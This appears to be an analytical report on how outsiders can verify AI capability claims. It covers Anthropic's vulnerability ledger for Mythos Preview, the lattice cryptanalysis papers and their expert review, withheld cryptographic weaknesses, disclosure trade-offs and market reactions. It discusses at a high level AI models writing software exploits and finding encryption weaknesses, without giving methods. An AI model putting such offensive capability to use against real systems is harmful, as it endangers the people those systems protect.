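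The defence is to publish a complete list and account for every entry on it. Anthropic's ledger does this in part. If the company withdraws an entry, the hash and date stay on the page, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the failures as well as the successes. But in November the ledger had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates. Anthropic decides which candidates to enter, and false alarms that it discards beforehand never appear. Readers can therefore hold Anthropic to what it has listed, but they cannot tell from the ledger how often the model was wrong.

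Another weakness is that the "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider should therefore rely on the earliest copy of the ledger that someone else saved. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each version of the page, so anyone who kept an old version's hash can tell whether the company has since altered that version. A developer that wants stronger proof can publish its hash somewhere it does not control. Since 1995 the timestamping company Surety has done this by printing hashes in the *New York Times*, where changing one would mean altering every surviving copy of the newspaper.

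Finally, a match does not show who found the flaw, so readers have to rely on the developer's account before crediting a model, as they do with a zero-knowledge proof.

### Evidence from outside the company

Results from other organisations are better evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities than hashes of findings that have not yet been revealed. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though the update does not say whether Mozilla put the same effort into both searches. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Both companies' figures come from Anthropic, but the companies could easily have contradicted them, and neither gains much from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own products.

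Readers can also examine some of the flaws. By November the dashboard linked to public advisories for widely used programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and LibreOffice. One flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, would have let an attacker pose as a bank by forging the certificate that identifies its website. A specialist can read the advisory and the repaired code instead of trusting a hash or Anthropic's counts.

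These repairs show that the flaws were real, but not that finding them took an exceptional model. In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering one, because the tester knows roughly where to look, but the result is still a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding flaws.

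Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws is better supported. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write a working attack on its own, and the Firefox comparison shows how much better Mythos Preview was at turning known flaws into attacks. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but its May update also cites outside ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. It also did best on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic benchmarks for writing attacks, although Anthropic had supported their development.

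Schneier's main complaint was about what Anthropic had left out. He compared the announcement to a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model raised false alarms, because skilled people would still have to sort through them if there were thousands. The 94.2% figure later published on the dashboard is a partial answer. But in the procedure Carlini and colleagues described, another agent screened the reports before any person saw them, so the figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the model raised before this screening. Carlini and colleagues also concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which software can confirm almost perfectly. They acknowledged that they could not check errors in a program's logic, such as a faulty login procedure, nearly as reliably.

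Schneier also suspected that the model would do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the programs that run medical devices, power stations and regional banks. A ledger of open-source flaws cannot show whether he is right, because much of the software in those systems is private. He called for independent audits, requirements to publish overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers.

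An audit of the existing list would be fairly cheap. Anthropic could pay a firm to check 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, chosen at random by an outsider. That would give the share of real flaws to within about five percentage points, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any flaws publicly.

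## Having outside experts and governments vouch for a finding

Readers learn nothing about a finding from a hash commitment until the developer opens it. A developer that wants people to act sooner can show its evidence to a few outsiders in confidence and let them say publicly what they think of it. This is called vouching. On 30 November 2026, for example, a group of cryptographers assessed new mathematical results from Anthropic, which published the results the same evening. Two days later, American security agencies warned of other weaknesses that AI companies had found, and the details remain secret.

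### Anthropic's lattice papers

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on grids of points called lattices. Breaking either one requires finding a grid point unusually close to a given position in hundreds of dimensions, which cryptographers expected to be too hard even for a quantum computer.

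Describing such a lattice takes many numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by using structured lattices, in which 256 numbers determine a whole 256-by-256 block. Each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, and the number pushed off the end moves to the front with its sign reversed. This pattern keeps keys short, but an attacker may be able to exploit it. Unstructured lattices lack this pattern and are less efficient.

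Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. On 16 November, Anthropic sent drafts to several cryptographers who later appeared as members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford University and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the algorithm's advantage is how slowly its running time grows. If the number of blocks is fixed and each block has size n, the running time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks.

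An attack's running time can grow slowly with problem size and still be too long for the attack to be useful at the sizes people need. In a constructed example, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1024.

| Block size n | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
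|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3136 |

The new attack does better only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, so the keys people use correspond to the first row. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest real keys. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports this figure as the number of qubits the attacker would need, but CIRG was counting operations.

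Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, or unstructured lattices with quantum computers. Its other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, while the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. The Block quotes Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake as warning that "history points to large constants melting". In the constructed example, researchers would have to reduce the constant from 16 to less than 2 before the new attack beat the old one at n = 256.

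CIRG advised organisations to continue replacing their older encryption, because a quantum computer could break it with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It recommended the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. It also advised designers to make it easy to swap one method for another. CIRG wants NIST to standardise a wider range of methods, even if some are less efficient.

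The group also asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each. Otherwise outsiders hear only about the attacks that worked, and cannot tell whether a system that nobody mentions is strong or untested. Anthropic partly did this by reporting where it had found no improvement, but it did not say how much effort it had spent.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the consequences for security. Someone still has to work out what resources an attack on real keys would require. In a July essay excerpted on the link blog skybrian, Green wrote that the need for people to check results would slow progress. CIRG's reviewers had two weeks, and they estimated the resources with help from AI models, using assumptions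 that favoured the attacker.

Once the papers were out, people no longer had to rely on the group. Researchers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published their own analysis the next day. MeriTalk reports that they too found the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic had shared its drafts in confidence, but according to NPR, researchers learned of the finding after a workshop on lattices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November.

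The public rumours began with a post by Scott Aaronson, which Mowshowitz dates to Wednesday 25 November. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’* reports that Aaronson had heard of a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break RSA, but was much less sure what the findings were. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of three breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a problem based on structured lattices. *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough on 26 November.

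On Friday 27 November, Aaronson wrote about a coming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not endanger systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). That post fits the lattice result, but his earlier post predicted that some of the secret algorithms would break systems in use. Accounts that mention only one post can therefore seem to disagree about the date and how alarmed he was. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* places the rumours in the Thanksgiving weekend, which began the day after Aaronson's first post.

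CIRG's website attracted attention on Sunday 29 November, when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to it. People took the link as a hint, and Weis had to say that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he was not announcing anything. The same day, someone who had seen the paper posted the hash of its title, and a stranger recovered the title from the hash overnight.

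By Monday, people not authorized to speak for Anthropic were reassuring the public. Nadim Kobeissi, who had a copy of the research, wrote that the result was very significant but not about RSA, and that it did not seem to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. Three reviewers anonymously told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. Hours before the release, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with OpenAI, Anthropic and federal officials. At about 6 p.m., Anthropic published the papers and CIRG released its assessment.

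On Tuesday Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to outsiders like him to calm people down. He had a point, because by 27 November Anthropic could have said that it had a theoretical result about lattices and that keys in use were safe. Attackers would have gained very little from this, since the attack was useless to them.

Anthropic may have had another reason for saying nothing. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of reporting by the *Financial Times* and the German news site Heise, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had contacted both companies about a different and more worrying discovery before the rumours began. A company in that position can truthfully deny that a lattice paper breaks RSA, but people will ask whether it has found anything else. If it denies every false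 rumour, they will notice the first one it doesn't deny. OpenAI took this risk on 4 December, when Mark Chen flatly denied an internet hoaxer's claim that there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can.

When outside experts vouch for one finding, readers can easily assume they are vouching for everything the company knows. Anthropic's thread of 30 November was accurate about the lattice results and did not mention any others. Some readers concluded that it had all been a false alarm, and Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure firm Helius, called it a "nothingburger". CIRG had said only that this attack did not threaten current standards, and had never said that Anthropic had no other findings.

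### The weaknesses that remain secret

Two days later the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread" threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to the lattice papers.

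That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they strongly supported the government's advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, added that the company had received a briefing about "something" that was a big deal, but that he could not yet give all the details.

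OpenAI and Anthropic cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement that OpenAI published on Saturday 5 December. They said that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The table compares what the public learned in the two cases.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, at sizes nobody uses | "Some" of the cryptography that protects the internet; NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
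| Method | Full papers and proofs | Withheld |
| Size of the effect | A formula for the running time and an outside estimate of the cost | Withheld |
| Computer needed | Quantum | Not stated |
| Time of discovery | In or before mid-November | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Threat today | None to keys in use | Not "immediate", or not "immediate and widespread" |
| Published outside review | CIRG, on the day of release | None by independent cryptographers accompanied the statement |

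The companies also said that the weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so they are not mistakes in one company's software. The companies did not say whether they had both found the same weakness. If they had, that would suggest others could soon find it too.

The agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a narrow threat now or a broad one later. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that there was no immediate threat to the public.

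The agencies gave reasons for hurrying. The NSA said adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect criminals and hostile states to acquire AI with similar abilities. The NSA also warned that buyers of new equipment without post-quantum protection may later have to replace the hardware. None of these reasons depends on the secret findings, and the NSA was already pressing for the change. NSA's *News & Highlights* lists a 1 October announcement of new post-quantum measures for national security systems. The only new information in December was therefore the statement that AI companies had found something.

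### What the two sides want

Mowshowitz records that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, criticised the announcements on the evening of 2 December. Buterin wanted open results or, failing that, the names of the affected algorithms and the size of the effect. Anyone who runs a large system can use these facts to decide what to change. If an attack makes a code a thousand times easier to break, slightly longer keys may be enough, but if it works against keys of any practical length, operators have to replace the whole method.

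Green's July essay offers some support for publishing. In a passage that Willison quoted, Green argued that AI became good at public cryptanalysis at the best possible time, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms. HAWK is a good example, since nobody depended on it when Anthropic published the attack. But the argument is weaker for methods already protecting bank accounts, because publishing an attack would help attackers before the replacements are in place.

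Aaronson (2025) made the case for withholding in *My Christmas gift*. He recalled that Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner explained nuclear fission in *Nature* in February 1939, but when Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need, they sent the result only through military channels. Aaronson expected that people who calculate the resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing too. Three months later, Google published its estimates but withheld the circuits, which partly bore out his expectation.

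The comparison is imperfect. The case for secrecy is stronger with encryption in one respect, because a state needed enormous factories to use what Frisch and Peierls knew, whereas a criminal may need only a program to exploit a weakness in encryption. But secrecy did not delay a defence in 1940, since nobody had to replace anything to be safe from the bomb, while defenders of encryption must know enough about a weakness to start replacing what it affects.

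OpenAI and Anthropic explained their own testing by citing Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Her argument is compatible with Buterin's demand, which came up the same week, because his concerns how much to publish after the research is done. A company can continue its research, name the affected algorithm and keep the method secret.

Goldwasser's argument is a better answer to the NSA's reported request. Accounts of that request differ. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) describes a request to either pause the research or limit it to small teams. In HeadTopics' version, those teams would work closely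 with the NSA. Agence France-Presse took the joint statement as a sign that the companies were continuing the research. The NSA did not immediately respond to its questions.

A complete pause would leave the United States less able to learn what other countries' models might soon discover. The milder request, to limit the work to small teams, is easier to defend because it would preserve this early warning while reducing the number of people who could leak a method. Excluding the outside cryptographers best able to judge the results would still be a serious loss.

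OpenAI and Anthropic are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. These restrictions could hinder university researchers who use the same models to look for weaknesses. The companies would then slow some of the legitimate research that Goldwasser defends while continuing their own.

New encryption protects only messages sent after it is installed, so an adversary that has recorded years of older messages could still read them if the method for breaking the old encryption became public. This is a reason to keep the method secret even after everyone has switched, but also a reason to tell defenders which algorithm to replace first, since adversaries can keep recording vulnerable messages until the switch.

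### Would naming the algorithm help attackers?

Attackers already know a good deal about which systems may be weak. The joint statement says that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected and rely on different mathematics from the systems with weaknesses. The most widely used methods that remain are RSA, elliptic curves and an older relative of elliptic curves. Rumours in late November had named RSA and elliptic curves, as well as the lattice problem that turned out to be in Anthropic's papers.

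Defenders' actions provide further hints. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods, including some that protect websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies, but suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. A hostile analyst might guess, perhaps wrongly, that elliptic curves are more vulnerable than long RSA keys. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call the listed methods broken, and that none had approval for national security systems anyway. Companies also have to give up elliptic curves because of the threat from quantum computers.

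Suppose a rival divides its AI agents equally among three possible targets and would find the weakness in 12 months. If it learned which target was right, it could put all its agents there and might finish in four months. If it could only narrow the list to two, it would need eight. The gain could be smaller, because tripling the number of agents rarely triples the speed.

Defenders could gain more from knowing the algorithm's name. A bank with 1,000 systems, 300 of which use the affected algorithm, might be able to upgrade 50 a month. If it knows which 300 are urgent, it can finish them in six months; otherwise, it may take up to 20 months to reach the last one. But if almost all its systems use the algorithm, knowing the name does little to help it decide where to start. The case for naming the algorithm depends on how common it is, which the companies know and could discuss with large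 users in private.

The amount of detail also matters, because a specialist would learn much less from "elliptic curves" than from the exact family of curves and the property that makes them weak. The leaked title of the lattice paper named the special number systems involved. A developer that names an algorithm can give only the broad name that an engineer would look for in an inventory.

The size of the effect is harder to disclose safely. An exact figure would give rivals a target, as Google's published limits did. A broad statement, such as "longer keys are enough" or "longer keys will not help", would answer the engineer's main question and reveal much less. On the public evidence, Buterin's minimum request seems reasonable if the companies answer it in these broad terms. Someone who knows the method might still see a danger that outsiders cannot.

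### When vouching is informative

Readers learn from an endorsement only if the reviewer would probably have refused to endorse a false claim. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true. A reviewer who studies the full evidence might endorse 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so an endorsement would raise the chance to 95%. A reviewer who hears only a briefing might endorse 95% of true claims but 60% of false ones, so an endorsement would raise the chance to only 61%.

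CIRG's members had the drafts and made their own estimate of the attack's cost. The eight companies' statement is much weaker evidence for the withheld findings, because Sabah reports that the other six had received a briefing and were asking the government for more detail. The companies endorsed the government's advice, which they could sensibly have done because of the quantum threat alone. The clearest public endorsement of a secret finding came from Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the *Financial Times* that there had been a new and valid discovery. HeadTopics' summary does not specify what evidence Whitehouse had examined.

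Endorsements are stronger evidence when the endorsers are independent of the developer and of each other. If three people who had only heard briefings made their mistakes independently, their endorsements together would raise the chance in the example to about 80%. If they had all heard the same briefing and would be misled by the same errors, it would stay at 61%. Two of the eight signatures belong to the companies that made the discoveries, and the other six may be based on a single briefing. The American agencies made their assessment together with the companies involved.

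CIRG was more independent, though not entirely separate from Anthropic. The company decided who received the drafts, and its engineer drew attention to the group's website. *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, an *Economist* article carried by the *Hindustan Times*, describes the group as having worked with Anthropic. But CIRG's assessment made the attack sound less impressive, which is some evidence that the group's role was not to advertise.

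An endorser's own interests also affect how credible its endorsement is. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has something to lose when the world replaces a weak method. That makes its call for replacement more believable, although it had already campaigned for post-quantum cryptography, so it gave up little more by issuing the December statement.

CIRG's members put their reputations at risk by signing up under their own names. Other cryptographers could read the papers the same evening, so a serious mistake would have embarrassed the members within days. The reviewers who spoke to NPR anonymously risked much less, though readers did not have to rely on them for long. When officials vouch for secret evidence, nobody can check their claims until the evidence comes out. That may take years, and by then the officials may have moved to other jobs.

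Outside experts vouch for a finding most convincingly when they act on it, as HAWK's designers did. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, Anthropic's attack cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. The designers withdrew the scheme from the competition a day later. They knew it better than anyone and had strong reasons to defend it, so a false claim would have been very unlikely to persuade them.

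### Earlier deadlines as evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their deadline for replacing their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March Google recommended a 2029 deadline, when most organisations were working towards 2030. American government agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for most other systems.

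A company that had invented the weaknesses would have less reason to disrupt its own engineering by changing its encryption early. But the companies would have had to make the change eventually, so the only extra cost is that of making it sooner. If the work costs $100 million and the company could otherwise earn 8% a year on the money, doing it three years early costs about $21 million, plus whatever the rush adds. That is not much for a company whose reputation depends on its models' abilities. So far the companies have only promised to make the change, although outsiders can test part of it by connecting to a public website and seeing which encryption methods it offers.

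The same decision by a company that gains nothing from OpenAI's or Anthropic's reputation would be better evidence. Google and Mozilla's move away from P-256 is some evidence of this kind, but Google also competes in AI, and neither company's decision proves that it has seen the secret findings. If Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle bring their own deadlines forward after learning more, outsiders can infer that the details worried them. If they learn more and keep their current deadlines, outsiders should take the warning somewhat less seriously. The agencies' joint statement set no new dates.

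OpenAI and Anthropic could also let a group such as CIRG examine the withheld findings. CIRG exists partly to advise researchers on how to disclose a break and whom to notify. Its members could say what they had seen, whether the attack works, whether longer keys would help and when they would review the need for secrecy, without describing the method. Each reviewer could leak the method or become a target for spies, but three or four reviewers working in a secure room would probably add little to the risk from the employees and officials who already know it.

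## How investors and markets read capability claims

Prices often move within minutes of an AI announcement, long before anyone could have checked the claim. A large move is poor evidence that the claim is true, because a price combines traders' guesses about whether it is true, what it would be worth if true, and what other traders will do.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. If a claim would add $40 a share and traders give it a 25% chance of being true, the price should rise to $110. It should rise by about the same amount for a claim worth only $11 a share that traders give a 91% chance. An outsider who sees a 10% rise cannot tell which of these happened. An investor who is sure that an alarming claim is false may still sell, expecting that others will believe it and sell too. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a newspaper contest in which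 readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick.

Prices can reveal a secret if people who know it trade on it. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, correctly identified lithium as the fuel in the new American hydrogen bomb by comparing the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals. RAND confiscated his paper. Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in 2014 and found that shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen 48% within three weeks of the March 1954 test. But Alchian already knew that the bomb worked and had a short list of metals to compare, while outsiders who read an AI announcement often don't know whether there is a secret.

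### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, with a paper describing it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion in market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

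DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.576 million alarmed investors because it suggested that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier in its report on V3, the model from which it built R1, rather than in the R1 paper. The company calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost about $294,000.

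Traders could check a good deal of this. They could run R1 themselves and compare prices. They could not see DeepSeek's accounts, but they could test whether the chip time was plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, which makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

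DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for the main stage of training. Each chip would have had to do about 340 trillion calculations a second to finish the work in that time. This is about a third of the chip's top speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, so the figure was believable for that stage.

Nvidia's shares fell a week after R1 came out and a month after the cost figure did. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for early usage figures and outside analyses to circulate. Growing public attention is another plausible explanation. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that by 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart. The share price alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

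Demand for chips did not fall. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and its shares had reached a new record by late June 2025. Taboga explains that cheaper models led people to use AI much more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Investors had reacted to a cost figure that was plausible within its narrow limits, but many wrongly concluded from it that demand for chips would fall.

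### Gene-editing shares

Anthropic announced its DNA finding on Wednesday 23 September 2026. By the close, shares in CRISPR Therapeutics and Beam had each fallen about 6%, Intellia 3%, Editas 8% and Prime Medicine 12%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRSP, NTLA, BEAM, PRME, EDIT Shares Slip*. Anthropic had described an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, found near a stretch of repeated DNA and a protein of unknown function. The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so only the combination was new.

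A biologist could look for the same pattern in public databases but could not use them to check whether the system edits genes. Anthropic had not claimed that it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study, but a finding at that stage is far from a competing medicine.

The falls look large for such an early result. If the system had a 5% chance of becoming a rival that halved a gene-editing company's value, the shares should have fallen by 2.5%, or less if the rival was many years away. A 6% fall implies a 12% chance. But some of the selling may have been unrelated to Anthropic. Prime Medicine had risen by at least 10% on Tuesday, so after Wednesday's fall it was no more than about 3% below Monday's close. Editas opened 7% higher on Wednesday before closing 8% lower.

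The later dispute over who deserved credit, which Scripps News reported in October, had no bearing on whether the system could treat a disease.

### Bitcoin

Bitcoin was falling before the American agencies issued their warning about cryptography on 2 December. It lost about 22% in November, from $77,000 to $60,000, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Investors withdrew $6.2 billion from American Bitcoin funds that month, and commentators blamed inflation and expected interest rate rises.

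Falling prices may have started one of the rumours. Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, searched for the origin of the story that an AI company had broken encryption. According to COINTURK's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı*, the earliest post he found was from 15 November, a day before Anthropic sent its lattice drafts to reviewers. An anonymous account had used the story to explain why prices were falling. As the story spread, it gave other people a reason to sell.

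Bitcoin was above $59,000 on the afternoon of 2 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026), and touched $50,855 the next day. AltcoinLog's *Bitcoin crash* (2026) notes that the NSA's press release mentioned neither Bitcoin nor elliptic-curve signatures, although the agency's guidance listed elliptic-curve methods among those to replace.

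Borrowing made the fall steeper. A trader who buys $10 of Bitcoin with $1 of savings and $9 of borrowed money loses the whole $1 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange automatically sells the coins before that happens, which lowers the price further. These sales happen regardless of what anyone thinks about cryptography. Exchanges closed about $1.56 billion of Bitcoin positions this way in 24 hours, 86% of them bets that the price would rise.

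Other news also helped push prices down. On Friday 4 December investors read that OpenAI was missing its sales targets, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8%, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin slides closer to $50,000 as tech doubts deepen* (2026). That evening the investor Martin Shkreli posted the claim about quantum computers that Mark Chen soon denied. Bitcoin fell from $48,100 to $42,000 within 35 minutes, according to Albeu.com's *Albanian-American’s OpenAI claim rattles markets as Bitcoin falls below $41,000*. Shkreli later admitted that he did not understand the claim. Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Falls as OpenAI Researchers Deny Viral Cryptography Claim* (2026) cites a report that nobody had identified a specific trigger for that evening's fall. By Saturday Bitcoin was below $41,000, about 31% lower than on Wednesday.

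Traders could check almost nothing about the weaknesses. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin does not use P-256, the elliptic curve people were worried about. That was only partly reassuring, because a general attack on elliptic curves would affect Bitcoin's curve too.

Investors could also watch for thefts, since every Bitcoin payment is public. Ynet cites an estimate that a powerful enough quantum computer could steal about 6.5 million coins, a third of the supply, including 1.1 million that people attribute to Bitcoin's anonymous creator. If those long-untouched coins moved, that would suggest someone could work out private keys. Nobody has publicly shown a key recovered in this way. This is some evidence that criminals do not have a working attack, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic have found, since neither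 is trying to steal coins.

The companies did not say in their joint statement on 5 December whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin. Its price recovered a little, to $43,540 early on Sunday. Most traders had no way to know whether Bitcoin was affected, and a false rumour could have caused much the same fall. Even if Bitcoin turns out to be affected, the fall would not show that traders knew.

### What event studies have found

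Because a single price move can have many causes, event studies average the moves around many announcements, in the hope that the effects of unrelated news will cancel out.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The shares most exposed to AI gained about 1.1 percentage points more than the least exposed over the three trading days around a release, after adjusting for the overall market. Around 36 releases by other developers, the difference was only 0.3 points. Investors evidently reacted more to well-known developers, but this does not show that they could judge the models. From the day of release to five trading days later, the results for the two sets of releases were closer, at 1.2 points for the five named developers and 0.7 for the others.

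Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around major AI releases, most of which were closed models that outsiders cannot download. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the sample to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, including 23 open models. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for the typical closed model and rose by about as much for the typical open one. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect on yields.

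Björkegren found no meaningful link between the bond market's reaction and how well a model performed, so a reader could not use the reaction to tell a strong model from a weak one. The window is about six weeks, which leaves plenty of time for other news. The results also assume that developers don't time releases around anything else that affects yields.

Taboga compared the market's response to R1 with its response to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% each time. But Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, so it posed less of a threat to chipmakers than to companies selling similar models. After its release, Nvidia fell 4.6%, while the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga does not treat these figures as the effect of the releases, because company earnings and the conflict between the United States and Iran were also moving prices.

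All these studies concern models that outsiders could use soon after the announcement, so they offer little evidence about how investors respond to unreleased models. Those responses may depend more on the developer's reputation.

### Trading on early knowledge

When a developer shares a finding privately, anyone it tells could trade on it before the public knows. Someone who heard about the December warning in advance, bet against Bitcoin at $59,000 and closed the bet at $41,000 would have made about 31% before costs.

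An investor who correctly judges a capability claim can still lose money. Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026) puts Bitcoin at $58,013 on the afternoon of 30 November, hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers. A reviewer who knew the papers were harmless to Bitcoin and bought then, expecting a recovery, would have lost about 30% by Saturday.

The documented cases involve prediction markets. In February 2026, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on these markets. The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts connected with OpenAI events. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its browser. The timing is suspicious but does not show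 who owned the accounts. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* reported later that year that American authorities had charged the engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million from bets on what people were searching for. That case involved search data, but staff at AI companies could misuse knowledge of an unreleased model in the same way.

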